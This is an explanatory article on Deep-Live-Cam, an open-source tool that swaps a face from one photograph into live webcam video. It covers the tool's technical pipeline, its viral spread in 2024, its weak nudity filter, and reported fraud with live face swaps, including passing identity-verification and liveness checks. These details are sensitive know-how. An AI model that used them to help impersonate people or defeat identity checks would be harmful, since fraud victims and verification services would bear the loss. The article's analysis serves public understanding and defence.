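# Deep-Live-Cam: the open-source tool for live face swaps from one photo

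## How one photo becomes a live face, and where the program came from (2017 to mid-2024)

Deep-Live-Cam is a free program that replaces a person's face in live webcam video with the face from a single photograph. It became widely known in August 2024, when it was trending on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code. People were alarmed by how little it needed. According to Creative Bloq's *OK, this viral AI live stream software is truly terrifying*, anyone with one picture of somebody could apparently perform live on the internet with that person's face.

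A deepfake is video, image or sound made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. Deep-Live-Cam makes one kind of deepfake, the face swap, which puts another person's face into a picture or video while keeping the original pose and expression. The source face is the photograph that supplies the new face, and the target video is the footage that receives it, here the webcam feed.

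The program is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. The code is stored on GitHub in a public project folder called a repository. Users can bookmark a repository with a star or make their own copy, called a fork. On 17 November 2026, Deep-Live-Cam had 98,186 stars and 14,329 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source software.

### From thousands of pictures to one

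According to InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025), the word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user of that name who began putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos in late 2017. (InsightFace is an open-source face-analysis project, and Deep-Live-Cam depends on its work.) The first deepfake programs had to learn each pair of people separately. The best known was DeepFaceLab, open source since 2018, which Petrov, Gao and colleagues describe in *DeepFaceLab* (2020). A neural network called an encoder compresses pictures of both people into a short code. Two other networks, called decoders, learn to rebuild the faces from that code, one for each person. Because both people share the encoder, the code comes to hold what their pictures have in common, such as pose and expression. To swap faces, the program encodes a frame showing person A and passes the code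 to person B's decoder, which draws B's face with A's expression.

B's decoder can draw only B, so each new person requires new pictures and new training. For a quick comparison, Petrov and colleagues allowed about three hours of training on one graphics card, which produced a face only 96 pixels across. They recommended far more material for good results, and their software accepts up to about 100,000 images. Unlike film stars, most private people don't have that much footage online.

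DeepFaceLive brought the method to video calls in 2021. Its developer, who goes by iperov, is also one of the main people behind DeepFaceLab. The Daily Dot reported that the program let users place another face over their own in Skype and Zoom. It could run live because the slow training was done beforehand, and applying a trained model to a frame is quick. On the project's GitHub page, iperov offered ready-made faces and described them all, except Keanu Reeves, as people who do not exist. The faces resembled real people more closely than that suggests, since *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) lists 14 celebrities for whom pre-trained DeepFaceLive models were available.

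The same GitHub page offered a second mode that let users swap a face in a webcam picture "using your own single photo". Ecosyste.ms records the last change to the DeepFaceLive repository on 28 July 2023, so a free tool for live swaps from one photograph was public at least a year before Deep-Live-Cam went viral. The paper *MobileFaceSwap* (2022) had already presented a method for swapping in any person's face in real time on a mobile phone.

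The gaze-tracking study also tried FaceShifter, a research method that needs only one picture. FaceShifter needed practically no setup, but its results looked worse than DeepFaceLive's at higher resolutions. It also ran slightly slower than real time, taking 11 to 12 minutes to process a ten-minute video in full HD.

Deep-Live-Cam's direct ancestor is roop, which a developer called s0md3v published in 2023. The user chose a picture of a face and a stored image or video, and roop created a new file with the face replaced. This required "no dataset, no training", according to the project's GitHub page. In an earlier version of that page, s0md3v called roop "just a hobby project I created to learn about AI", said that better deepfake software already existed, and described a built-in check meant to stop the program from working on inappropriate media.

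With roop, s0md3v made it convenient to use inswapper, a pre-trained model from InsightFace that does the hard part of the face swap. In a copy of roop's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, the central function is a single line that passes the source face and one frame to inswapper. *ALADDIN* (2026), a paper on a newer face-swap method, dates the model to 2022.

s0md3v then stopped working on roop, citing on its GitHub page a lack of "interest or time" to keep overseeing the project. The developer added that the program still worked but would receive no more updates.

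Kenneth Estanislao, known on GitHub as hacksider, owns the Deep-Live-Cam repository, which was created on 24 September 2023. Estanislao extended roop's code to work with a live webcam as well as stored files. eWeek fairly described the result as several existing software packages in one interface. By November 2026, 85 contributors had made 548 recorded changes to the code, with more than two thirds of the changes coming from Estanislao and one other developer, KRSHH.

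### One frame, step by step

Video is a run of still pictures, and the program works through them one at a time.

1. *Find and align the face.* A detector locates the face in the webcam frame and marks five points on it: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The program rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points fall in standard positions, then cuts out a square of 128×128 pixels.
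2. *Describe the source face.* A face-recognition network turns the photograph into an identity embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents whose face it is. The photograph never changes, so the program does this once, at the start.
3. *Generate the new face.* inswapper takes the square from step 1 and the 512 numbers from step 2 and produces another 128×128 square. It shows a face with the identity of the photograph and the pose and expression of the person at the webcam.
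4. *Paste it back.* The program reverses the rotation and scaling, puts the new face where the old one was, and blends the edges into the surrounding picture.
5. *Sharpen it, if the user wants.* A second pre-trained model, GFPGAN, redraws the face with finer detail.

At 30 frames a second, the program has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind the recognition network in step 2, reports that computing one embedding took 8.9 to 15.4 milliseconds, depending on the size of the network. Repeating step 2 for every frame would therefore use between a quarter and a half of the time available.

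Even so, the program can fall far short of the target. *Real-Time Deepfake Face Swapping for Security Training*, by the security firm VerSprite, reports speeds on a laptop with an NVIDIA RTX 4080 graphics chip. The plain swap ran at around 15 frames a second, or about 67 milliseconds a frame. With GFPGAN switched on, it ran at 5 frames a second at most, or at least 200 milliseconds a frame. Sharpening took roughly twice as long as everything else combined, so a user of that laptop had to choose between smooth movement and a sharp face.

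### Why one photograph is enough

DeepFaceLab had to be trained on a specific person's face. The newer tools contain two networks that have each learned something general about faces, and the photo only determines which face they apply it to.

The recognition network comes first. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on sets of labelled photographs, one of which held 5.8 million pictures of about 85,000 people. The network turns each picture into a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length one, so that every picture becomes a point on a sphere. Each person in the training set has a centre on the same sphere. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between a picture and the centre of person $j$, and $y$ is the person the picture really shows, training minimises

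$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

averaged over the pictures. Here $s$ is a fixed scale (64 in their experiments) and $m$ is a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Without $m$ this is the ordinary loss for sorting pictures into classes. The margin makes the task harder on purpose: the network has to place a picture correctly even after a handicap of 29 degrees, and this pushes pictures of one person close together and different people further apart.

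After training, Deng and colleagues discarded the list of 85,000 centres and kept the part that computes the vector. That part usually places two photographs of the same person near each other on the sphere, even if it has never processed that person before, so one photograph is enough to fix roughly where the person lies.

The generating network has to draw a face from such a point. *SimSwap* (2021) is a published example, built to move the identity of any source face into any target face while keeping the target's expression and direction of gaze. *Facke* (2022), a survey that rebuilt the method, explains how the identity gets in. An encoder first turns the target picture into a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record what is where in the image. A series of blocks then adjusts each map $x$ by an operation called adaptive instance normalisation:

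$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, v) = \sigma_v \, \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu_v$$

The fraction removes the map's average $\mu(x)$ and spread $\sigma(x)$. The network then applies a new spread $\sigma_v$ and average $\mu_v$, both computed from the source's identity embedding $v$. The map keeps its layout, which preserves the pose and whether the mouth is open or closed, but its overall statistics now come from the source. A decoder turns the adjusted maps back into a picture.

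Training such a network is difficult because nobody has a photograph of A's face making B's expression in B's living room to compare the output with. SimSwap instead uses a weighted sum of penalties. The heaviest, with a weight of 30, uses the recognition network to compare the identity embeddings of the output and the source. Another, weighted 10, applies when source and target show the same person, and penalizes any difference between the output and the target. A third, also weighted 10, compares the output and the target in the last few layers of a network trained to tell real faces from generated ones, which keeps expression and lighting close to the target's. The rest reward realism and keep training stable. Because the training pairs cover many people, the network learns a rule for applying any embedding to any face. *ID-Eraser* (2026) calls this pattern, extracting an identity and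 injecting it, the dominant design for modern face swapping.

inswapper fits the pattern from the outside. In the model's README (the introductory page of a repository), InsightFace gives its input and output size as 128×128 pixels and warns that it accepts embeddings only from one particular ArcFace model. How InsightFace trained it is another matter. The GitHub project *ReSwapper*, an attempt to rebuild inswapper, could recover the structure of the network by inspecting the published file, but its developer notes that InsightFace has released no information on the training losses. So SimSwap is a good guide to why a model like inswapper can work, and no proof of how this one came about. InsightFace markets the model as open source, which is true only in a limited sense: anyone can run the finished network, but the recipe for training it is missing.

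ReSwapper also gives an idea of how much training one-photo users avoid. Its developer reports about 12 hours for 50,000 training steps on a mid-range graphics card and shows results after 1,019,500 steps, which would take about ten days at that pace. The training also relied on the original model, since the developer suggests using inswapper's output as the example swaps. But the model has to be trained only once, and then it works for any face.

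GFPGAN doesn't need training on the particular person either. In *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) combined a network that cleans up damaged pictures with one already trained to generate realistic faces at 512×512 pixels. They trained the combined model to restore 70,000 high-quality photographs that they had blurred, shrunk and compressed.

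### Where the swap goes wrong

Most of the visible faults follow from this design. The program has to enlarge a 128-pixel square about threefold to cover a face 400 pixels wide on the screen, so each generated pixel covers nearly ten pixels of the final picture. Eyelashes, stubble and skin texture are smaller than that, so the face looks soft next to the sharp hair and collar around it.

GFPGAN produces more than enough pixels to fix this, but the detail it adds is typical of faces in general, so it cannot restore a scar that the 128-pixel version has lost. Wang and colleagues used ArcFace to measure the angle between the restored face and the true one, and got 34.6 degrees for the full model. When they removed the layers that carry the layout of the input picture into the generator, the angle rose to 74.8 degrees, and the restored faces no longer kept the person's identity. Their test pictures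 were badly degraded, so a clean webcam swap should produce a smaller angle than either of these.

Side views are hard because one eye and one corner of the mouth are hidden, so step 1 loses some of the points it relies on. A single photo from the front also shows very little of the nose's shape from the side, so the network has to fill in a plausible one. GFPGAN does not fix this, since Wang and colleagues report that it produces unnatural faces for extreme head poses.

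A hand across the cheek falls inside the square that inswapper redraws, and the model may smear it or paint face over it. DeepFaceLab users deal with this by manually labeling hands and glasses in their own footage and training a separate network to cut them out, which is slow. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested how well such movements reveal a face swap in 108 live sessions, with six people impersonating 24 identities. Unusual poses and covered faces could expose errors, though some of the requested gestures helped little or not at all. The study used DeepFaceLive and another program, FaceFusion, so its results apply to Deep-Live-Cam only by analogy.

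Lighting is less of a problem than it used to be. In *Advancing High Fidelity Identity Swapping for Forgery Detection*, Li (2020) showed an older method lighting a nose incorrectly because such methods drew the new face with little information about the scene. inswapper starts from the target face and can carry over some of its light, but the program still has to blend a generated patch into a real picture. Li also points out that blending loses any part of the source face outside the patch. The hair, the ears and much of the outline of the head remain those of the person at the webcam, and a poor match there weakens the likeness however good the face is.

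InsightFace sells better models, so it has an interest in pointing out such limits. Its *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing* advertises closed versions with improved facial detail, lighting and handling of covered faces, which are roughly the areas where the open model falls short. VerSprite's testers also saw defects in the mouth, which they blamed on a shortage of pictures of the inside of the mouth in the training data.

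Deep-Live-Cam changes only the picture, so the person at the webcam keeps their own voice unless they use another program to disguise it.

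## August 2024: the viral week, the warnings and the promised safeguards

Deep-Live-Cam had been public for more than ten months before most people heard of it. On 9 August 2024, an X user called joao posted a webcam clip with the face of J.D. Vance, then the Republican candidate for US vice president, swapped in live. In the post, which TechSpot reproduced, joao wrote that the tool "took me 5 minutes to install". Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub* lists Mark Zuckerberg, George Clooney and Hugh Grant among the other faces people used.

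On 12 August another X user, Del Walker, announced that the program was first on GitHub's trending list, which ranks projects by the attention they have gained recently. The tutorial *How to use Deep Live Cam Real-Time Face Swap* (2024), published on 16 August, reports more than 1,600 new stars within 24 hours. TechSpot called the program's time in first place brief, but on 20 August Fortune's *The AI election nightmare is just beginning* (2024) described two weeks of viral posts on X about a tool it called "Deep-Fake-Cam".

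TechSpot attributed the surge to the example videos, and nothing in this coverage points to a technical breakthrough that week. DeepFaceLive already offered live swaps from one photograph, but far fewer people had seen a stranger do it at home and say how little time it took.

### What people feared

Fraud by video call was a common worry. TechSpot expected it to become more frequent and to affect ordinary people as well as public figures. Ordinary people are at risk because the tool needs only one photograph, and almost anyone with a social media profile has a clear picture online. Đuđić, in *This real-time webcam deepfake tool raises alarms*, called the program "scary as hell" and wrote of serious concerns about the future of digital identity.

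The illustrator Corey Brickley joked on X that the technology industry's recent inventions all seemed to belong to the "Fraud skill tree", and reminded everyone to agree on code words with their parents. TechSpot considered the code words reasonable advice. A family chooses a word in advance, and a relative who calls to ask for emergency money has to give it. An impostor using a face swap would still need to know the word.

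With a US presidential election less than three months away, journalists also worried about politics. eWeek reported fears ranging from financial fraud to election interference. Fortune reported that the developer had used a single image of Elon Musk to appear as him in live video, but noted that many political fakes are jokes or provocations not meant to be believed. The clips that made Deep-Live-Cam famous were similarly harmless, since the people who posted them were openly showing off the software.

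In *New Tool for Creating Deepfakes for Free Rekindles Debate on the Dangers*, Márquez mentioned scams and disinformation and pointed to one existing defence, the labels that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok put on AI-generated content. Those labels help with published videos but don't protect someone who answers a private video call.

The reporting on quality was more restrained than the headlines. TechSpot wrote that the results were "not flawless" and that users still had to imitate the other person's voice and mannerisms. Biometric Update saw problems with the size of the neck, as might be expected when the program replaces only the face, but still found the swaps "remarkably convincing". These impressions came from short clips that users had chosen to post, so they are weak evidence of how convincing a swap would be in a twenty-minute conversation with a colleague.

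Biometric Update also featured ID R&D, which sells deepfake detection and so gains from public alarm. The company's chief scientist had successfully tested its detector on DeepFaceLive and an app called SwapFace. We can't tell from those tests how well the detector would work against Deep-Live-Cam.

### The $25 million precedent

Several articles cited a recent case of fraud by faked video call. In February 2024, news broke that an employee in Hong Kong had transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video conference with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and other executives. According to TechSpot, the employee was the only real person on the call. The employer was Arup, a British engineering firm.

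TechSpot cited the case in a discussion of real-time fraud but did not report whether the faces on the call were live. In February 2024, Hong Kong police said they believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing footage of the executives. The figures on the screen mostly gave instructions and did not really converse with the employee.

If the police were right that the fraudsters used a recording, Arup is a poor example of a live face swap, though it still shows how much money a faked meeting can move. It also indirectly supports the worry about live tools. The fraudsters had to keep the conversation one-sided because they couldn't answer unexpected questions with a recording, whereas someone using a live swap could. But the fraud succeeded anyway, which suggests that the quality of the video may matter less than the authority of the person it seems to show.

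The case also came six months before Deep-Live-Cam became famous. The repository already existed, but neither TechSpot nor Biometric Update connects it to the fraud.

TechSpot's other precedent is less similar to live face swapping because it faked only a voice. Before the New Hampshire primary in early 2024, someone used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting.

### What the developers promised

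In a disclaimer in the project's README, the developers had described the software as "a productive contribution to the rapidly growing AI-generated media industry" (quoted by Márquez) and given examples such as animating a character or using one as a model for clothing. They wrote that they knew about possible unethical uses and that a built-in check stopped the program from processing nudity, graphic material and sensitive material such as war footage. The program they had built on, roop, had come with a similar assurance.

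In the rest of the disclaimer, the developers said that users who wanted to swap in a real person's face should get that person's consent and label the result as a deepfake when posting it. The developers said they would not be responsible for what users did. They also said they might shut the project down or add watermarks to the output if the law required it.

Consent and labelling are sensible requests, but the program cannot enforce them. In the copy of its interface code on Hugging Face, the user picks a source photograph from a folder, and the program checks only that the file is an image, not whose face it shows. The labelling advice concerns content posted online, so it fits an artist's video much better than a live call, where the other person would need to know about the face swap before the conversation starts.

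A disclaimer of responsibility may affect what users can demand from the developers, but it is harder to see how it could bind the victim of an impersonation, who never installed the program or agreed to anything.

The promise of a shutdown is weaker than it sounds because the code is released under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). The licence text, included in Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, makes the permissions it grants, including running, changing and sharing the program, "irrevocable" for anyone who meets its conditions. If the developers deleted their repository, people who already had a copy, including the owners of thousands of forks, could lawfully keep using and sharing it.

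If the developers added a watermark to the official version, anyone able to edit the code could also remove it, and the licence would let them distribute the result. The watermark would still mark the output of people who install the standard program unchanged, which may be most users, but not the output of a determined fraudster.

### What the content filter does

The filter is the only safeguard that exists as code, so people can check it. The copies on Hugging Face are undated, and someone other than the developers uploaded them, so they show how the filter worked in one version of the program but not necessarily in others.

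In that version the filter relies on a single classifier, OpenNSFW2, which estimates the probability that a picture is NSFW ("not safe for work"), as its GitHub page explains. The filter code, also on Hugging Face, rejects a picture when that probability is above 0.85. For a stored video, it tests one frame in every hundred and rejects the whole file if any tested frame is over the limit. At 30 frames a second, that means one test about every 3.3 seconds, so a shorter explicit shot could be missed between tests.

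The filter has no second classifier for violence or war. OpenNSFW2 is based on a model from Yahoo, which limited the original to pornographic images and stated that it did not cover graphic violence. This version therefore has no visible check for the war footage mentioned in the disclaimer, although a picture of a bombed street might trigger the filter by accident.

The filter is also off by default. The settings file on Hugging Face sets it to false, and the program runs the classifier only if someone changes that value to true.

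Journalists who looked at the program in 2024 noticed a switch in its window that let users turn the NSFW filter on or off. In the Hugging Face copy, the switch is still in the code, labelled "NSFW filter", but a developer has disabled those lines, so it no longer appears in the window. A control for correcting bluish webcam pictures sits in almost the same place. Because the filter was off by default, removing the switch left ordinary users with no obvious way to turn it on. An earlier README for Deep-Live-Cam lists a typed command that activates the filter, in a section headed "Unmaintained".

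Even a user who found that command would get no protection in live mode, the feature that made the program famous. In this version, the program runs the filter before swapping a face in a preview of a stored picture or video, but the webcam loop has no content check. It reads a frame, resizes it, swaps the face, sharpens the result if the user has asked for that, and displays it.

Speed might explain the omission, since running another neural network would slow a program that already struggles to reach 30 frames a second. But the developers could have checked one webcam frame every few seconds, much as they do with stored video.

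The situation may have changed by November 2026. Ecosyste.ms still lists OpenNSFW2, the nudity detector, among the packages the project depends on. The list also includes PySide6, a toolkit for building windows and buttons, and no longer includes the toolkit used in the Hugging Face copy. The developers have evidently rebuilt the interface, but the list doesn't show whether the new one turns the filter on or applies it to the webcam.

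### Why a nudity filter cannot stop fraud

Even if the developers fixed all of this, so that nobody could switch the nudity filter off and it checked every live frame without error, it would not stop a fraudster from video-calling an accountant with the face of the company's finance director.

The classifier receives a picture of a clothed person in an office and correctly returns a probability close to zero, so the call goes through. A better classifier would not help, because the picture itself contains nothing objectionable. The harm is that the caller is impersonating the finance director without consent and the accountant is about to send money, which the classifier cannot detect from the pixels.

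Lowering the limit from 0.85 would only hurt honest users, because the program would start to reject people in swimwear long before it rejected a man in a suit.

A safeguard against impersonation would have to check whose face is being used. The program could refuse the faces of well-known people, perhaps by comparing the source photograph's identity embedding with a stored list. This would have blocked the Vance clip, but it would not have protected the finance director, whom no such list would include. The program could instead require proof that the person in the photograph had agreed, perhaps by asking them to appear on camera first. That would protect private people too, but it would also block harmless parody. Because the code is open, a programmer could remove the check.

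A working nudity filter could still make one kind of abuse less convenient. Biometric Update cites a report from the identity-verification company Veriff, published in the same week, which found that people often use face swaps to make pornographic deepfakes. But the filter does not address the video-call fraud that dominated the headlines. Readers who learned in August 2024 that the program had "security restrictions", as Márquez put it, could easily have assumed that they covered both.

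### Mixed messages, before and after the viral week

It is unclear from the project's other pages how seriously the developers took the filter. Estanislao had earlier run a project called roop-cam, which he archived on 22 May 2024. According to its GitHub page, roop-cam was a fork of "nsfw-roop", by a developer called GosuDRM. The name "nsfw-roop" suggests a version of roop without the content check, and in the Deep-Live-Cam README the developers later thanked GosuDRM for "the open version of roop".

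For a time, the one-line description of Deep-Live-Cam on GitHub also included the word "uncensored", while the developers promised a built-in check elsewhere. "Uncensored" was more accurate, because the filter was off by default. The word was gone from the description that Ecosyste.ms recorded in November 2026.

After the viral week, a version of the README had a "Benchmarks" section that consisted of an animation and the line "Nearly 0% detection!" The developers did not say how many videos they tested or how. An animation file in an upload of the project is named "deepwarebench", so the claim probably comes from a test with Deepware, a deepfake scanner. One result from one scanner would not show that detectors in general fail.

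The line may have been a boast about realism, but it fits poorly with the advice to label every deepfake, because someone who openly labels a video has little need for it to escape detection. The developers later removed the line.

They also suggested using the program to surprise people on Omegle, a website that paired strangers for video chats and had closed in November 2023. The prank is mild, but it depends on the other person not knowing that the face is false. The disclaimer's rule on consent protects only the owner of the face, not the stranger on the call.

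Installation also became easier. In August 2024 TechSpot said that users needed a basic understanding of programming. The later README warned that manual installation was "not for beginners" and recommended ready-made builds to "non-technical users", which it advertised as producing a live deepfake in three clicks. The project later offered builds named "Ultimate".

These builds raise a licensing question. The AGPL lets anyone charge for copies of the code, but InsightFace licenses inswapper, the model that does the swap, under separate terms. The README says the model is for non-commercial research only. A person could therefore be allowed to sell the program but not a show performed with it, even though the README lists live shows among its uses. Whether a particular build breaks InsightFace's terms depends on what it contains, how the developers distribute it and whether they have separate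 permission. As a safeguard, the restriction might make a streamer with sponsors hesitate, but it would not deter a fraudster.

The developers came closest to replying in the same README, above a list of press coverage. "We are always open to criticism and are ready to improve", they wrote, adding that this was why they had not cherry-picked the articles. The list includes Creative Bloq's "truly terrifying" and Đuđić's piece on identity theft. Including the hostile headlines was fair, but the developers did not answer the point about fraud, and the warnings also work as advertising on a page that invites people to download the program. Further down, they thanked the users who had helped the project "go viral".

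## Documented misuse, and what cannot be traced to the tool (late 2024 to 2026)

By the end of 2024, security researchers had tested Deep-Live-Cam against online identity checks and found a guide to it on a criminal forum. Police and journalists have since documented many cases of fraud with live face swaps, but they have rarely said which program the fraudsters used, so the evidence about Deep-Live-Cam itself is much weaker than the evidence about live face swaps in general.

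Many of the cases involve a "know your customer" (KYC) check, which a bank or cryptocurrency exchange uses to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. Online, the customer usually photographs an identity document and then shows their face to the camera, and software compares the two. Some providers add a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, often by asking the customer to blink or turn their head. Unlike a printed photograph, a live face swap can reproduce these movements because a real person is making them underneath.

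### Evidence that names Deep-Live-Cam

TrendAI's *AI vs AI* describes the most direct test (the security company Trend Micro now publishes its research as TrendAI). In 2024 the researchers used two open-source programs, Deep-Live-Cam and the Deepfake Offensive Toolkit from the security firm Sensity, to put the faces from their own passports onto a colleague in live video. The passport picture could be as small as 200×260 pixels, with official stamps across it. Both programs gave "very good results", and the researchers concluded that such tools were effective against at least two major KYC providers.

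That conclusion covers the two programs together, and the details about Deep-Live-Cam alone are less clear. One provider, Veriff, accepted a swapped face despite its liveness check, but TrendAI does not specify which program produced the face. For the other, IDScan, the captions credit Sensity's toolkit, which apparently produced the fake that scored 99 on the test for spoofed faces and 87 on the match with the document. A score of 70 was enough to pass either. IDScan made no liveness check, so the researchers could upload still pictures, and the result provides little evidence about live video.

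For Deep-Live-Cam alone, the evidence is therefore the researchers' good opinion of its output and possibly their success at Veriff. They needed a few attempts at IDScan and gave no failure rate for either provider, so the test shows that someone could get through in 2024 but not how often. Trend Micro sells deepfake detection, so it has an interest in the threat being taken seriously.

Another Trend Micro paper, *Deepfake It ‘til You Make It*, by Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini, describes a guide posted on a criminal forum in November 2024. It explained how to make deepfakes with Deep-Live-Cam, including live ones for a webcam, in enough detail for any reader to follow. Criminals were therefore interested in the program within three months of the viral week. It is unknown whether anyone who read the guide went on to commit fraud.

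Other sellers used different software. In January 2025, one offered custom deepfake images for KYC checks, named DeepFaceLive and DeepFaceLab as the tools, and claimed to have passed the checks at two cryptocurrency exchanges. Sancho and colleagues think criminals use deepfakes mainly to get past KYC checks, probably because anonymous exchange accounts are useful for laundering money.

404 Media's 2025 article *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* comes closest to showing that fraudsters use the program. The journalist had followed fraud channels on Telegram for months and watched recordings of scammers using someone else's face to court elderly people on video calls. The article describes three set-ups. Two rely on the face-swap apps Amigo AI and Magicam, and the third on DeepFaceLive and "DeepLiveCam", which need a more powerful laptop. Fraudsters seem to change apps whenever a better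 or cheaper one appears. 404 Media does not connect any recorded call or particular victim to Deep-Live-Cam.

A man who calls himself Format Boy and teaches these methods online told 404 Media that live swaps were good enough for romance fraud but "not quite yet" for KYC checks. But David Maimon, who heads fraud research at the security company SentiLink, showed the journalist a video of a deepfake passing the identity check of the payment service Cash App. Both could be right about the checks they knew, since providers test for quite different things.

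Nobody seems to have published a police or court case that names Deep-Live-Cam as the software used, at least not in English, Chinese or Japanese. Such a case may still exist in a court file or a local newspaper.

### Live swaps by unnamed programs

In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over romance scams that had allegedly taken $46 million. According to The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*, police said the group first sent victims AI-generated photos of attractive people. When a victim asked for a video call, the scammers used deepfake software to change their appearance and voice. The group also ran fake trading platforms, where it persuaded victims to invest in cryptocurrency.

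*Deepfake lovers swindle victims out of $46M in Hong Kong AI scam* (2024) mentions Deep-Live-Cam as an example of how common live deepfakes had become, not as the ring's software. The Record names no program, and since Deep-Live-Cam does not change voices, the ring must have used at least one other tool. FrankonFraud's *27 Arrested In $360 Million DeepFake Scam Syndicate* describes a realistic face-swap program and gives "Perhaps" as the answer to whether the ring used it.

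The Record doesn't give a date for the start of the fraud. The ring was probably active before Deep-Live-Cam's viral week, because $46 million would be a lot to take in the two months after it. Other romance scammers were already using live face swaps months before the tool went viral, when WIRED's *The real-time deepfake romance scams have arrived* (2024) described the practice among the Yahoo Boys, fraudsters typically based in Nigeria.

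The clearest police case of someone using a live face swap to try to pass an identity check comes from Spain. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that national police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people. He wanted digital certificates, which people in Spain use to prove their identity online and sign legally binding documents. During a live video check, his software failed briefly and the camera showed his own face.

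Such a glitch would be consistent with Deep-Live-Cam, which works frame by frame. If its detector misses the face in one frame, that frame can go out unaltered. But DeepFaceLive and many other programs also work frame by frame, so the glitch is not enough to tell which program was used.

Some cases that made headlines as deepfakes involved little or no live swapping. CyberSec24's *FBI Seizes Deepfake Video-Call Crypto Theft Network* (2026) describes North Korean hackers who stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months through fake video meetings. They showed the victim either a recording of someone the victim knew or a deepfake of a prominent person in the industry. A few seconds later, they faked a sound problem and offered a repair link meant to install malware. The false face had to be convincing for only those few seconds, so a recording was enough, as Hong Kong police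 believed it had been in the Arup case.

OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) reports that police in Qingdao, China, broke up a network that had produced over 50,000 moving face videos to get past facial recognition. The fraud was much larger than in the Spanish case, but it used stored videos, which don't require a live tool.

### Job applicants

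An impostor can also use a live face swap to get hired. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how hard this would be. One researcher with no image-editing experience and little knowledge of deepfakes produced a live false identity for a job interview in 70 minutes, using a graphics card bought in late 2020. Each identity required a single picture, taken from a website that generates faces of people who do not exist. The longest step was connecting the swapped video to the video-call software. The researcher used free tools that Unit 42 does not name, so the experiment shows how accessible live face swapping in general had become.

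A Polish AI company interviewed two candidates who both appeared to be deepfakes. The interviewers suspected that one person was behind both, partly because the second candidate was noticeably more confident with questions the first had already heard. Unit 42 found that the details matched the known methods of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. A swapped face lets one worker apply for the same job several times and keeps the worker's real face off wanted posters.

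The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published the multinational *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* on 31 July 2026. It lists several warning signs, including video that seems "manipulated or artificially generated", a refusal to join video meetings and a request for payment in cryptocurrency. The alert names no program and doesn't estimate how many applicants swap their faces. According to the alert, the workers also increasingly send other people to interviews in their place. These stand-ins don't need face swaps.

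Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* reports that the US Treasury put the earnings of North Korean IT worker schemes at nearly $800 million for 2024. That figure includes earnings from workers who never used a deepfake, so it doesn't measure deepfake fraud.

### Paid tools for fraudsters

Fraudsters who don't want to install free software can buy a finished product. One is Haotian AI, which its makers market to scammers. In 2026 a journalist obtained it and described testing it in 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*. On a Microsoft Teams call, another man appeared with the journalist's face, and the swap held while he pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin.

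404 Media found that Haotian AI had earned its creators more than $4 million. It concluded that the product was "likely based on open source face swap tools" and that its real selling point was technical support. If so, people are using free code that they could not have set up themselves. 404 Media does not name the tools, and Deep-Live-Cam is only one of several candidates.

Another product, JINKUSU CAM, became known in April 2026. Its seller offers it specifically for defeating KYC checks, according to Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof*. The article cites VECERT Analyzer for the claim that the tool uses InsightFace for its live swaps. Deep-Live-Cam also depends on InsightFace, which supplies face-analysis software to a great many projects. *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, which presents a system for catching live face swaps, also used InsightFace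 to find the faces. The report on JINKUSU CAM supports a shared supplier and perhaps a shared model, but it is not evidence that the seller copied Deep-Live-Cam's code.

### Why it is hard to identify the program

Deep-Live-Cam runs on the user's own computer, so no company has a record of who used it or whose photograph they chose. Sancho and colleagues urge deepfake platforms to keep detailed server logs, which would provide evidence. That could work for face-swapping websites, but a program on a fraudster's laptop has no such server. Local tools also produce very little network traffic, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), so an internet provider or employer has little to notice.

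The video itself is not much help in identifying the tool. Users don't have to leave a watermark in the picture. An expert might recognize the soft, 128-pixel face typical of inswapper, but roop, FaceFusion and thousands of forks of Deep-Live-Cam can run the same model. Video-call software also compresses the picture, which hides some of the detail an expert would want, and the victim may not have recorded the call.

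The fraudster's computer would be far better evidence of which program changed the face. Police seized computers in Hong Kong and an encrypted laptop in Spain, so they may know more than they have published. But fraud is about deception and money, and a prosecutor can often prove both without identifying the program.

Some writers also deliberately leave out the tools' names. WIRED did so to make the scams harder to copy, and the World Economic Forum removed the names from its review to reduce the potential for misuse. The lack of named cases is therefore weak evidence that criminals avoid Deep-Live-Cam. Its fame could also produce false attributions, since it is an obvious example for journalists to mention when writing about a fraud, whether or not it was used.

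### How many tools can do this

The World Economic Forum review covered 17 face-swap tools discussed or advertised on criminal forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five could really swap faces live, and only three of those could send the result into an identity check. Two of the 17 had special handling for lighting, and none could clone a voice. About 11 were meant for entertainment or creative work.

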